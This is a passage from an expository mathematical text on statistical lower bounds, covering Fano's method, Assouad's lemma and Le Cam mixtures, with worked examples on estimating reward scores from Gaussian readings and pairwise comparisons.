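The proof splits the uncertainty about $V$ that remains once $\hat V$ is known into two parts. The first is whether the guess $\hat V$ is right. It is wrong with probability $P_e$, so this part is at most $H_2(P_e)$. The second is the value of $V$ once we know whether the guess is right. No uncertainty remains if it is right, and $M-1$ candidates remain if it is wrong, so this part is at most $P_e\log(M-1)$.

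In symbols, let $E=1$ if the guess is wrong and $E=0$ if it is right. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
H(V|\hat V)&=H(V,E|\hat V)\\
&=H(E|\hat V)+H(V|E,\hat V)\\
&\le H_2(P_e)+P_e\log(M-1).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $V$ and $\hat V$ together determine $E$, and the second is the chain rule for entropy. The last line uses the fact that knowing $\hat V$ cannot raise the average uncertainty about $E$. Equality holds if every guess has the same chance of being wrong and, after every guess, the other $M-1$ instances are equally likely.

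Most applications use a simpler form. When $V$ is uniform, $H(V|\hat V)=\log M-I(V;\hat V)$. Replacing $H_2(P_e)$ by its largest value, $\log2$, and $\log(M-1)$ by $\log M$ gives

$$P_e\ \ge\ 1-\frac{I(V;\hat V)+\log 2}{\log M}.$$

The guesser starts with $\log M$ nats of uncertainty and has to remove nearly all of it to be reliable. With 8,192 instances, for example, the initial uncertainty is 9.01 nats. If the guess carries 3 nats of information about $V$, it is wrong at least 59.0% of the time. The original inequality gives 59.2%, so the simplified bound is only slightly weaker here.

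The simplified inequality is useless with two instances, because its right-hand side is never positive. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the original inequality in that case, which becomes $I(V;\hat V)\ge\log2-H_2(P_e)$. For the answer that wins 55% of its comparisons, each comparison provides at most 0.00498 nats, and an error of 5% requires 0.495 nats, so at least 100 comparisons are needed. This bound is slightly stronger than the 81 from the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality but much weaker than the 167 from the Hellinger distance. Reducing the error to 0.1% raises the bound only to 138, because the uncertainty between two instances is at most $\log2$ nats.

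IISc's *Fano's method* gives a different proof that compares the actual guess with one made without looking at the data, which is right with probability $1/M$. This proof leads to the generalised forms of the inequality.

### From the guess to the data

The mutual information $I(V;\hat V)$ still depends on the estimator behind the guess. To remove that dependence, write $Y=(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)$ for the data. The guess is computed from $Y$ alone, so someone who already has $Y$ learns nothing more about $V$ from it, and

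$$H(V|\hat V)\ \ge\ H(V|\hat V,Y)=H(V|Y),\qquad\text{so}\qquad I(V;\hat V)\le I(V;Y).$$

This is the data processing inequality. It applies to every estimator, including a randomised one. Combined with the reduction from estimation to testing, it gives Fano's method. If every two of the $M$ instances are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart,

$$R_n\ \ge\ g(\varepsilon)\left(1-\frac{I(V;Y)+\log2}{\log M}\right).$$

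We now need a set of instances with large $M$ and $\varepsilon$ but small $I(V;Y)$.

### Packing the cube

A natural first construction gives each of the $d$ scores one of two values, 0 or $a$, which produces $2^d$ reward vectors, the corners of a cube. Neighbouring corners differ in one score and are only $a$ apart, while opposite corners differ in all $d$ and are easy to distinguish. *Constructing Alternatives for Fano's Method* (Kandasamy, Calle-Saldarriaga and Zamir, 2024) shows that for Gaussian readings this imbalance removes the dimension from the bound. To keep opposite corners hard to distinguish, $a^2$ has to shrink like $1/d$ unless $\log M$ grows in proportion to $d$. Here $\log M$ does grow in proportion, but the separation $a$ between neighbours does not increase with $d$, so the bound is still only of order $\sigma^2/n$.

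The remedy is to discard most corners and keep a set in which no two are close. By the Varshamov-Gilbert bound, for $d\ge8$ there is a set of at least $2^{d/8}$ binary vectors of length $d$ in which any two differ in at least $d/8$ places.

We can build such a set greedily. We choose any binary vector, strike out every vector that differs from it in fewer than $d/8$ places, and repeat with the vectors left until none remain. Each step strikes out at most $2^{0.544d}$ vectors, by the standard entropy bound on sums of binomial coefficients, so the set has at least $2^{0.456d}$ vectors. For $d=100$, an exact count shows that each step strikes out at most $1.21\times10^{15}$ of the $1.27\times10^{30}$ vectors, so the set has at least $10^{15}$ vectors, or about $2^{49.9}$. The Varshamov-Gilbert bound guarantees only $2^{12.5}$, or about 5,800.

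Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives two other constructions. One draws $2^{d/20}$ vectors of random signs, which are likely to be far apart in high dimension. The other fills the unit ball with points more than $\frac12$ apart until no more fit. Balls of radius $\frac12$ around these points cover the unit ball, since any uncovered point could have been added. Each of these balls has $2^{-d}$ of the unit ball's volume, so there are at least $2^d$ points.

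### Bounding the mutual information

When the observations are independent given $V$, we can bound the information in each one separately using the earlier rule $I(V;Y)\le\sum_iI(V;Y_i)$. The rule holds because $H(Y)\le\sum_i H(Y_i)$ and, by conditional independence, $H(Y|V)=\sum_iH(Y_i|V)$. Scarlett and Cevher prove a similar inequality, with $I(V;Y_i|X_i)$ in the sum, for a learner who chooses each query $X_i$ based on earlier answers. They warn that $V$ may no longer be uniform given the learner's choice of query.

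To bound a single term, or the whole dataset at once, let $P_v$ be the distribution of the data under instance $v$ and $\bar P$ the average of these distributions. For any other distribution $Q$,

$$\frac1M\sum_v\mathrm{KL}(P_v\|Q)=I(V;Y)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar P\|Q).$$

The last term is never negative, so the average KL divergence to any auxiliary distribution $Q$ is an upper bound on the mutual information. The largest divergence to $Q$ is also an upper bound, often easier to calculate. (One corollary in Scarlett and Cevher's chapter prints the smallest divergence instead, but that cannot be right, since choosing $Q=P_1$ would make it zero for any amount of data.)

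Using each $P_w$ in turn as $Q$ and averaging gives the pairwise bound

$$I(V;Y)\ \le\ \frac1{M^2}\sum_{v,w}\mathrm{KL}(P_v\|P_w)\ \le\ \max_{v,w}\mathrm{KL}(P_v\|P_w).$$

Pairwise divergences are easy to calculate, but the bounds they give on mutual information can be several times too large. For one Gaussian rating whose true score is $+b$ or $-b$, the largest pairwise divergence is $2b^2/\sigma^2$ and the average over all ordered pairs is $b^2/\sigma^2$. The divergence from an auxiliary Gaussian centred at zero is only $b^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Scarlett and Cevher find that choosing an auxiliary distribution is usually slightly simpler as well.

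A single auxiliary distribution works badly when the instances fall into distant clusters. Suppose there are $N$ distributions $Q_1,\dots,Q_N$ such that every $P_v$ has a KL divergence of at most $\kappa$ to one of them. Let $Q$ be their average. Since $Q\ge Q_j/N$ for every $j$, using $Q$ in place of the nearest $Q_j$ adds at most $\log N$ to the divergence, so

$$I(V;Y)\le\log N+\kappa.$$

If there are 16 clusters, with a divergence of at most 1 nat from each member to its cluster's centre and 50 nats between members of different clusters, the average pairwise bound is about 47 nats. The covering bound is only $\log16+1\approx3.8$ nats, because the data can provide at most $\log16$ nats of information about the cluster, even if they identify it exactly.

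Coverings are most useful when the unknown is a whole function. Scarlett and Cevher estimate a probability density on $[0,1]$ that stays above a positive constant and whose total rise and fall is bounded. The logarithm of the size of the largest packing at spacing $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$. For these densities the KL divergence is at most a constant times the squared distance, so covering them to within a KL divergence of $\kappa$ per observation takes $\log N$ of order $1/\sqrt\kappa$. The mutual information over $n$ observations is then at most of order $1/\sqrt\kappa+n\kappa$, which is of order $n^{1/3}$ when $\kappa\approx n^{-2/3}$ balances the two terms. Fano's inequality gives a useful bound when $\log M$ is somewhat larger than this, so $\varepsilon$ is of order $n^{-1/3}$. The squared error is therefore at least of order $n^{-2/3}$, and this rate is the best possible.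 They note that for vectors of fixed dimension, instances chosen close together usually give stronger bounds than a covering of the whole class.

### Counting yes/no answers

Suppose there are $M=2^{20}$ candidate rewards, about a million, and the learner may ask any yes/no question about the true one. It has to name the true reward with error probability at most $\delta=0.1$. If the answers are noiseless, $n$ of them can take at most $2^n$ values, so $I(V;Y)\le H(Y)\le n\log2$. Fano's inequality gives

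$$P_e\ \ge\ 1-\frac{n\log2+\log2}{20\log2}=1-\frac{n+1}{20}.$$

An error of at most 0.1 requires $n+1\ge18$, or at least 17 answers. In general the requirement is $n\ge(1-\delta)\log_2M-1$.

Direct counting shows how loose this bound is. Each sequence of answers leads to one guess, so $n$ answers can identify at most $2^n$ of the $2^{20}$ rewards. Seventeen answers can identify at most one eighth of them, so the error probability is at least 87.5%, while Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only 10%. The learner needs 20 answers, and asking for the binary digits of the index one by one achieves this with no errors. Keeping $H_2(0.1)$ instead of replacing it with $\log2$ raises Fano's requirement from 17 to 18.

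Now suppose each answer is right only 75% of the time, independently of the others. A Bradley-Terry comparison is this reliable when the two rewards differ by $\log3\approx1.10$. Let $U_i$ be the correct answer to question $i$. The observed answer depends on the true reward only through $U_i$, so $I(V;Y_i)\le I(U_i;Y_i)$. The observed answer has at most 1 bit of entropy, and 0.811 bits of that remain when we know $U_i$, because

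$$0.25\log_2\frac1{0.25}+0.75\log_2\frac1{0.75}\approx0.811 .$$

Each answer therefore supplies at most 0.189 bits about the reward. The learner needs 17 bits, so it needs at least $17/0.1887\approx90.1$ answers, or 91 in whole numbers. If the answers were right only 55% of the time, each would supply about 0.0072 bits and the learner would need at least 2,353.

A simple method is to ask for each of the 20 binary digits 23 times and take the majority, which uses 460 answers. Each digit is then wrong with probability 0.46%, and the whole index with probability 8.9%. Better-designed questions can reduce the number of answers, but Fano's inequality rules out any method that uses 90 or fewer. The bound also applies to adaptive questions, because choosing a question based on earlier answers doesn't make its answer more reliable.

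### A hundred scores at once

Suppose again that we have Gaussian readings of the whole score vector, with $d=100$ and total squared error as the loss. Tulsiani adds the variances of the $d$ averaged scores to get the risk of the average reading, $100\sigma^2/n$. The Gaussian-prior argument for a single rating applies to each score separately, so no estimator has a lower worst-case risk. Since $100\sigma^2/n$ is therefore the exact minimax risk, we can compare Fano's lower bound with it to see how much the method loses.

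Take the $M\ge2^{d/8}$ binary vectors from the Varshamov-Gilbert bound and multiply them by $a>0$. Every two differ in at least $d/8$ places, so their squared distance is at least $a^2d/8$. Setting this equal to $(2\varepsilon)^2$ gives

$$\varepsilon^2=\frac{a^2d}{32}=3.125\,a^2 .$$

No two vectors differ in more than $d$ places, so the KL divergence over $n$ readings is at most

$$\frac{n\,a^2d}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{50\,na^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

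The packing has $\log M\ge12.5\log2\approx8.664$. Writing $u=na^2/\sigma^2$ and substituting into Fano's method gives

$$R_n\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,3.125\,u\left(1-\frac{50u+\log2}{8.664}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,3.125\,u\,(0.92-5.771u).$$

The bound holds for every $a$, so we can choose $u$ to maximise it. The maximum is at $u=0.92/(2\times5.771)\approx0.0797$, where

$$R_n\ \ge\ 3.125\times0.0797\times0.46\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\approx0.11\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

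This is smaller than the true minimax risk by a factor of nearly 900. Repeating the calculation for general $d>8$ gives

$$R_n\ \ge\ \frac{\log2}{512}\left(1-\frac8d\right)^2\frac{d\sigma^2}{n},$$

which grows in proportion to $d$ once $d$ is large, as the true risk does. Kandasamy and colleagues use the same packing with a simpler choice of $a$ and get $\frac{\log2}{1024}\,d\sigma^2/n$ for $d\ge32$.

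The constants matter if we want a sample size. With $d=100$ scores, $\sigma=1$ and a target of 0.01 for the total squared error, the average needs 10,000 readings, and so does any other method. The Fano bound shows only that at least 12 are necessary. At this $d$ it is weaker than Le Cam's bound of $0.332\sigma^2/n$, and it is stronger only above about 260 scores.

Better choices at two steps recover much of the loss. The point with all scores equal to $a/2$ is at squared distance $a^2d/4$ from every instance, so centring an auxiliary Gaussian there cuts the KL bound to a quarter of its previous value and makes the risk bound four times as large. Using the greedy set's $2^{49.9}$ vectors instead of the guaranteed $2^{12.5}$ increases the risk bound by a further factor of almost five.

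| Instances for $d=100$ | Bound on mutual information | Lower bound, in units of $\sigma^2/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| All $2^{100}$ corners of the cube | Largest pairwise KL | 0.085 |
| Varshamov-Gilbert, $2^{12.5}$ | Largest pairwise KL | 0.11 |
| Varshamov-Gilbert, $2^{12.5}$ | Auxiliary Gaussian | 0.46 |
| Greedy set, $2^{49.9}$ | Auxiliary Gaussian | 2.2 |
| Points filling a ball, $2^{100}$ | Auxiliary Gaussian | 2.1 |
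| Exact minimax risk | | 100 |

For the ball, lecture slides from Stanford use an auxiliary Gaussian at the centre to bound the mutual information by $nr^2/2$ for radius $r$ and unit variance. Even the best of these bounds is too small by a factor of about 46. Part of the remaining loss comes from reducing estimation to a test, which treats the squared error as zero when the estimate is less than $\varepsilon$ from the true value and as $\varepsilon^2$ otherwise. According to IISc, loose constants make the methods of Le Cam, Assouad and Fano ineffective for some problems, such as showing when an estimator can do better than chance.

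The packing also has to suit the loss. If the loss is the largest error in any single score, the minimax risk is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log d/n}$, but IISc shows that a packing counted by volume gives a lower bound of order only $\sigma/\sqrt n$. A packing of $d$ instances, each with one non-zero score, recovers the factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$.

The same instances give the right rate when the learner knows in advance that at most one of the $d$ scores is non-zero. Tulsiani sets that score to $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, so that every two instances are $2\varepsilon$ apart and have a KL divergence of $2n\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$ over $n$ readings. Fano's method then gives a lower bound on the squared error of order $\sigma^2\log d/n$. For $d=4{,}096$, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives a lower bound of $0.87\sigma^2/n$, while the plain average has risk $4{,}096\sigma^2/n$. Here the gap is mostly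 due to the estimator. Tulsiani instead keeps only the entry of the average that is largest in absolute value and sets the others to zero. He bounds the risk of this estimator by about $180\sigma^2/n$ for $d=4{,}096$, and by a constant times $\sigma^2\log d/n$ in general.

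## What each method misses and how they are combined

For estimating $d$ scores from Gaussian readings, Le Cam's method gave a lower bound of order $\sigma^2/n$ whatever $d$ is, and Fano's gave the correct order, $d\sigma^2/n$. But Fano's method also misses part of the difficulty when we require high confidence. Suppose the learner must estimate the whole score vector to within distance $\varepsilon$, with failure probability at most $\delta$.

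### Dimension and confidence

For Le Cam's method, we take two score vectors just over $2\varepsilon$ apart. Their KL divergence is about $2\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$ per reading, so the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality requires

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1{4\delta}.$$

For Fano's method, we take the $2^d$ points that fill a ball and give the ball radius $4\varepsilon$, so that every two points are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. An auxiliary Gaussian at the centre limits the mutual information to $8n\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$. An error probability of at most $\delta$ requires at least $(1-\delta)\,d\log2-\log2$ nats, so

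$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2\log2}{8\varepsilon^2}\,\bigl((1-\delta)d-1\bigr).$$

As $\delta$ shrinks, this requirement levels off, because the data never have to supply more than $\log M$ nats of information. Scarlett and Cevher describe the typical Fano condition as $n\ge n^*(1-\delta-o(1))$, where $n^*$ doesn't depend on $\delta$ and $o(1)$ vanishes as the problem grows.

The loss comes from bounding the information in $n$ observations by $n$ times the information in one, not from Fano's inequality itself. If the better answer wins 55% of comparisons, this bound allows 140 comparisons to remove all 0.693 nats of uncertainty about which answer is better. They actually remove about 0.41 nats, and a majority vote is still wrong 12% of the time. Later comparisons remove less and less uncertainty, but each adds the same amount to the bound.

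Any learner has to satisfy both requirements. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so we can add the two bounds and halve the result:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\left[\frac12\log\frac1{4\delta}+\frac{\log2}{8}\bigl((1-\delta)d-1\bigr)\right].$$

For small $\delta$, $n$ must therefore be at least of order $\sigma^2(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. The average of the readings achieves this order. Its error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$ times the length of a vector of $d$ independent standard normal variables, and that length exceeds $\sqrt d+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. So $\sigma^2\bigl(\sqrt d+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\bigr)^2/\varepsilon^2$ readings are enough, and this number is at most $2\sigma^2(d+2\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. Lower bounds for inverse reinforcement learning combine the two methods in the same way.

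For $d=100$, $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the numbers of readings are:

| $\delta$ | Two points require | Fano requires | Enough for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81 | 815 | 15,495 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 622 | 858 | 23,277 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 1,313 | 858 | 30,394 |

With a hundred scores, the two-point requirement exceeds Fano's only when $\delta$ falls to around $10^{-8}$. With thousands of features, the confidence term hardly matters at any plausible failure probability. This term matters when $d$ is small, such as when a learner must pick the better of two answers.

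### Assouad's lemma

Le Cam's method tests a single direction, whereas Assouad's lemma runs $d$ two-point tests side by side. Its instances are all $2^d$ corners of the cube in which each score is 0 or $a$, and it needs a loss that adds up over the scores, $L=\sum_jL_j$. Suppose that whenever two corners $\theta$ and $\theta'$ differ only in score $j$, every output $x$ satisfies $L_j(\theta,x)+L_j(\theta',x)\ge\Delta$. Then

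$$R_n\ \ge\ \frac{d\,\Delta}{2}\Bigl(1-\max_{\theta,\theta'\text{ neighbours}}\mathrm{TV}(P_\theta,P_{\theta'})\Bigr).$$

To prove this, we draw a corner uniformly at random. For each score $j$, the corners split into $2^{d-1}$ pairs that differ only in that score. By Le Cam's argument, the average of $L_j$ over each pair is at least $\frac\Delta2(1-\mathrm{TV})$. Averaging over the pairs and summing over the $d$ scores gives the lemma.

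For squared error, $\Delta=a^2/2$. Neighbouring corners differ in one score, so the total variation between them is the same as for a single Gaussian score. The best spacing therefore gives a lower bound of $0.332\sigma^2/n$ per score and $0.332\,d\sigma^2/n$ in total. For $d=100$ this is $33\sigma^2/n$, compared with $2.2\sigma^2/n$ for the best Fano bound in the previous section and a true minimax risk of $100\sigma^2/n$. Fano's method was weaker on the full cube because opposite corners are easy to tell apart, but Assouad's lemma uses only neighbouring corners. IISc's *Lecture-25* states the lemma for any loss with the weak triangle inequality, but this more general version gives a bound half as large for squared error.

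Venkataramanan and Johnson (2017), in *A strong converse bound for multiple hypothesis testing*, report that Yu found little practical difference between Fano's and Assouad's methods, and that she quoted Birgé as saying Fano's "could also replace Assouad's Lemma in almost any practical case". This is fair for rates, but here the constants differ by a factor of 15. Assouad's lemma is better when the loss adds up over coordinates and neighbouring hypotheses are easy to compare. It also doesn't require finding a packing.

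Assouad's lemma works badly when the loss isn't a sum over coordinates. If the loss is the largest error in any single score, two corners are $a$ apart whether they differ in one score or in all $d$. When they differ in all $d$, the loss per coordinate is only $a/d$, so the lemma gives a bound of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$, without the factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$ that Fano's method gave.

Sparse rewards cause a similar problem. When at most $s$ of the $d$ scores are non-zero, Fang Han (2016), in *Lecture 8*, derives a minimax squared error of order $\sigma^2s\log(ed/s)/n$ from a packing that varies which scores are non-zero. A cube built on $s$ fixed scores gives only $\sigma^2s/n$, because the learner already knows which scores can be non-zero. With $s=10$ and $d=4{,}096$, the missing factor $\log(ed/s)$ is about 7. Assouad's lemma also bounds an expected loss, so we still need the two-point method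 to get the $\log(1/\delta)$ term.

### Repairing the plain Fano bound

The simplified form of Fano's inequality gives no useful bound for $M=2$, so Scarlett and Cevher use the exact entropy form for a learner that chooses a setting $x$ between 0 and 1. Its loss is $\frac12(x-x^*)^2$, where $x^*$ is the unknown best setting. The two instances put $x^*$ at $\frac12-\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ and $\frac12+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The two losses add up to at least $2\varepsilon$ at every $x$, so no setting has loss below $\varepsilon$ under both. Each query returns the loss and its slope with Gaussian noise, which gives at most $2\varepsilon/\sigma^2$ nats of information about the instance. After $\sigma^2\log2/(4\varepsilon)$ queries, at least half of the initial $\log2$ nats of uncertainty remains, so the error probability is above 10% and the expected loss is above $\varepsilon/10$. Reaching an expected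 loss of $\tau$ therefore takes at least $\sigma^2\log2/(40\tau)$ queries, and stochastic gradient descent needs only a constant factor more.

Approximate recovery removes the need for a packing. It counts a guess as wrong only if it lies more than a distance $t$ from the true instance. If at most $N_t$ instances lie within $t$ of any one guess, and $V$ is uniform, then

$$\mathbb P\bigl(\text{distance}(V,\hat V)>t\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{I(V;\hat V)+\log2}{\log(M/N_t)}.$$

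We can now use every corner of the cube. For 100 scores, count a guess as wrong if it differs from the truth in at least 16 scores. Each differing score means an error of at least $a/2$ in that score, so the squared error is at least $4a^2$. The best choice of $a$ gives $R_n\ge2.2\,\sigma^2/n$, the same bound as the greedy packing, without constructing a packing.

Scarlett and Cevher also give a continuous version, in which $V$ is uniform over a region and a ratio of volumes replaces $M/N_t$. For a ball of radius $r$, the denominator becomes $d\log(r/\varepsilon)$. With $r=\sqrt e\,\varepsilon$, the continuous version raises the number of readings required in the first row of the table from 815 to 3,444.

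The Gaussian prior used earlier, this time combined with mutual information, removes the rest of the loss in the squared-error problem. If each score has an independent $\mathcal N(0,s)$ prior, an estimate with total mean squared error $D$ must contain at least $\frac d2\log(sd/D)$ nats about the scores, while $n$ readings provide only $\frac d2\log(1+ns/\sigma^2)$. So $D\ge sd/(1+ns/\sigma^2)$, and this bound again tends to $d\sigma^2/n$ as $s$ grows. The factor of about 46 lost with the best packing therefore came from the packing, the test and the bound on the information, not from the data processing inequality.

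For a discrete $V$ with a non-uniform prior, the original inequality can be weak. Suppose a million or so candidate rewards ($2^{20}$) have prior probabilities $\frac12,\frac14,\frac18$ and so on. Without data, the best guess is wrong half the time, but Fano's inequality guarantees only 8%, because it treats every wrong guess as leaving a million equally likely candidates. The proof that compares the actual guess with a blind one avoids this. Let $P_0$ be the error probability of a guess that has the same distribution as $\hat V$ but is independent of $V$. Data processing for the KL divergence gives

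$$I(V;\hat V)\ \ge\ P_e\log\frac{P_e}{P_0}+(1-P_e)\log\frac{1-P_e}{1-P_0}.$$

In the example, $P_0\ge\frac12$, so zero information gives the bound $P_e\ge\frac12$, which is exact. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) generalises this kind of comparison to learners who choose what to observe, and recovers all three classical methods as special cases.

The comparison with a blind guess also works for other divergences that satisfy a data processing inequality, including total variation, the squared Hellinger distance and the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(P\|Q)=\mathbb E_Q[(P/Q-1)^2]$. If $V$ is uniform and the average chi-squared divergence from the instances to $Q$ is $\bar\chi^2$, a guess of $V$ is right with probability at most $1/M+\sqrt{\bar\chi^2/M}$.

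Such bounds can show that the error tends to 1, where Fano's inequality shows only that it cannot vanish. If the data supply at most $\alpha\log M$ nats, Fano's inequality gives an error of at least about $1-\alpha$. Information theorists call this a weak converse, and they call a proof that the error tends to 1 a strong converse. Venkataramanan and Johnson prove that for every $\lambda>0$ and every auxiliary distribution $Q$,

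$$P_e\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1+\lambda}{(\lambda M)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}}\left[\frac1M\sum_{v=1}^M e^{\lambda D_{1+\lambda}(P_v\|Q)}\right]^{1/(1+\lambda)},$$

where $D_{1+\lambda}(P\|Q)=\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E_Q[(P/Q)^{1+\lambda}]$ is the Rényi divergence. It approaches the KL divergence as $\lambda$ goes to zero, and larger values of $\lambda$ give more weight to large likelihood ratios. For Gaussians with equal variance, it is $1+\lambda$ times the KL divergence.

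For the ball of $2^{100}$ score vectors, the information from 433 readings is at most half of $\log M$, so Fano's inequality gives an error of at least 49%. The new Rényi bound with $\lambda=0.41$ gives 99.5%. This advantage disappears when the data are nearly sufficient. At 800 readings, Fano's inequality still gives 6.7%, while the Rényi bound with the same auxiliary Gaussian gives no useful bound for any $\lambda$. Unless there is a better $Q$, this seems to contradict the paper's claim that its approach can always replace Fano's inequality and give tighter bounds. The approach does give substantial gains elsewhere. In compressed sensing, which recovers a sparse vector from linear measurements, it improves an earlier lower bound on the squared error by a factor of nearly 8.

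The two-point bound is still needed alongside a strong converse. The strong converse shows that even a learner allowed to fail 90% of the time needs roughly $n^*$ observations, while the $\log(1/\delta)$ term in the two-point bound concerns learners that must almost never fail.

### Mixtures in Le Cam's method

Le Cam's method has a different weakness when the target is a single number that depends on many unknown scores. Any one pair of instances tells the learner exactly which change to look for. Yu's version of the lemma, which the blog post on her chapter restates, hides this by using two sets of rewards. If the separation condition holds for every reward in one set paired with every reward in the other, then

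$$R_n\ \ge\ \frac\Delta2\bigl(1-\mathrm{TV}(\bar P_0,\bar P_1)\bigr),$$

where $\bar P_0$ and $\bar P_1$ are any mixtures of the data distributions within each set. The proof is the same as before, because the worst risk in a set is at least its average under the mixture's weights.

Suppose we want to know whether $d$ answers differ in quality at all. Either every score is zero, or the squared scores add up to $r^2$, and a wrong verdict has loss 1. If we test zero against one fixed vector of scores, the learner can project the average reading onto that vector, and the best test is wrong with probability $\Phi(-r\sqrt n/(2\sigma))$, which doesn't depend on $d$.

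Now let each score be $+a$ or $-a$ at random, so that $r^2=da^2$ and the learner doesn't know the direction. A mixture of product distributions is not itself a product, so we can't add up KL divergences over the readings. We can calculate the chi-squared divergence from the zero instance directly:

$$\chi^2(\bar P_1\|P_0)=\cosh\!\left(\frac{na^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{d}-1 .$$

Since $\mathrm{TV}\le\frac12\sqrt{\chi^2}$, a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1 leaves an error probability of at least 25%. For $d=100$, the divergence reaches 1 at $r^2=11.8\,\sigma^2/n$, where a fixed pair gives an error probability of 4.3%. For $d=10{,}000$, it reaches 1 at $r^2=118\,\sigma^2/n$, where the fixed pair's error probability is about 3 in 100 million. The smallest detectable $r^2$ therefore grows at least like $\sqrt d\,\sigma^2/n$, and a test based on the sum of the squared average scores achieves this rate.

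Estimating the entropy of a distribution over $k$ options needs mixtures too. The two-point bound from earlier is only the second term of the tight rate, which Yanjun Han's lecture gives as

$$\left(\frac{k}{n\log n}\right)^2+\frac{(\log k)^2}{n}$$

once $n$ is at least of order $k/\log k$. With a million options and a million observations, the first term is 0.0052 and the second 0.00019, before constants. The first term reflects the many options that appear rarely or never in the data, and the proof compares two random families of distributions that produce nearly the same pattern of counts.

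## Estimating reward scores from pairwise comparisons

Each Gaussian reading in the last two sections covered all $d$ scores, whereas a comparison involves only two answers and yields a single bit. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) find the minimax risk for such data up to constant factors, using Fano's method for the lower bound and maximum likelihood for the upper bound. Their results cover a family of noise models that includes Bradley-Terry and Thurstone.

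### The comparison graph

Let $\theta$ be the list of scores of $d$ answers. In comparison $i$, a person sees answers $a_i$ and $b_i$ and prefers $a_i$ with probability $F\big((\theta_{a_i}-\theta_{b_i})/\sigma\big)$. $F$ is the logistic function for Bradley-Terry and $\Phi$ for Thurstone, and a larger $\sigma$ means noisier choices. The scores again sum to zero, and Shah and colleagues also require each to lie between $-B$ and $B$.

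The comparison graph has a point for every answer and a line between any two answers that someone compares. If the graph has two separate pieces, adding a constant to every score in one piece doesn't change the probability of any observed comparison's outcome. The graph therefore has to be connected, because otherwise we can't learn how scores in one piece compare with scores in the other, however much data we collect.

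Let $x_i$ be the vector with $+1$ in place $a_i$, $-1$ in place $b_i$ and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian of the graph is $L=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, and for any vector of errors $v$,

$$\|v\|_L^2=v^\top Lv=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(v_{a_i}-v_{b_i})^2 .$$

The squared data semi-norm $\|v\|_L^2$ is the average squared error in the score gaps between answers that people compared. Suppose half of the comparisons are between answers 1 and 2 and the other half are between answers 2 and 3, and the estimated scores are off by $v=(0.1, 0, -0.1)$. Both compared gaps are off by $0.1$, so $\|v\|_L^2=0.01$. The gap between answers 1 and 3 is off by $0.2$, but it isn't included in the average because nobody compared those two answers.

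### How much one comparison can reveal

Fano's method needs a bound on the KL divergence between the data from two rewards. For Bradley-Terry with $\sigma=1$ we can derive one directly. Let $A(s)=\log(1+e^s)$, so that $A'(s)=F(s)$. When the gap is $s$, a win for the first answer has log-likelihood $s-A(s)$ and a loss has $-A(s)$. The divergence between gaps $s$ and $t$ is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_s\|P_t)=A(t)-A(s)-F(s)(t-s)=\tfrac12F(u)\bigl(1-F(u)\bigr)(s-t)^2$$

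for some $u$ between $s$ and $t$, by Taylor's theorem. Since $F(1-F)$ is at most $\frac14$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_s\|P_t)\le\frac{(s-t)^2}8 .$$

For gaps of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ this is the earlier bound of $\varepsilon^2/2$. Summing over $n$ comparisons gives $\frac n8\|\theta-\theta'\|_L^2$.

Shah and colleagues prove a version for their whole family, $\frac{n\zeta}{\sigma^2}\|\theta-\theta'\|_L^2$, where

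$$\zeta=\frac{\max_{0\le x\le 2B/\sigma}F'(x)}{F(2B/\sigma)\,(1-F(2B/\sigma))}.$$

For the Bradley-Terry model with $B=\sigma=1$, this formula gives $\zeta=2.38$, which is 19 times the constant $\frac18$. The journal version (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) prints 1.43, which does not follow from the formula.

### The rate in the data semi-norm

Hard instances have to be far apart in the data semi-norm $\|\theta\|_L$, which weights some directions more than others. Shah and colleagues remove the weighting by changing coordinates. They write $L=U^\top\Lambda U$, where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and set $u=\sqrt\Lambda\,U\theta$, so that $\|\theta\|_L$ is the Euclidean length of $u$. When the comparison graph is connected, $L$ has $d-1$ positive eigenvalues, so $u$ has $d-1$ free coordinates.

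The rest follows the recipe for the cube. A Varshamov-Gilbert set supplies binary vectors that differ in at least 1% of their places, with $\log M\approx0.30d$. They scale these vectors so that the KL divergence between any two instances is at most $0.01d$. The data then supply about 3% of the information needed to identify the instance, and Fano's inequality gives

$$\sup_\theta\ \mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_L^2\ \ge\ \frac c\zeta\,\frac{\sigma^2d}n$$

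for every estimator, with a numerical constant $c$. The theorem requires $n$ to be at least of order $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(L^\dagger)/(\zeta B^2)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(L^\dagger)$ is the sum of $1/\lambda$ over the positive eigenvalues. With fewer comparisons the instances would need scores outside $[-B,B]$. The graph affects this condition but not the rate.

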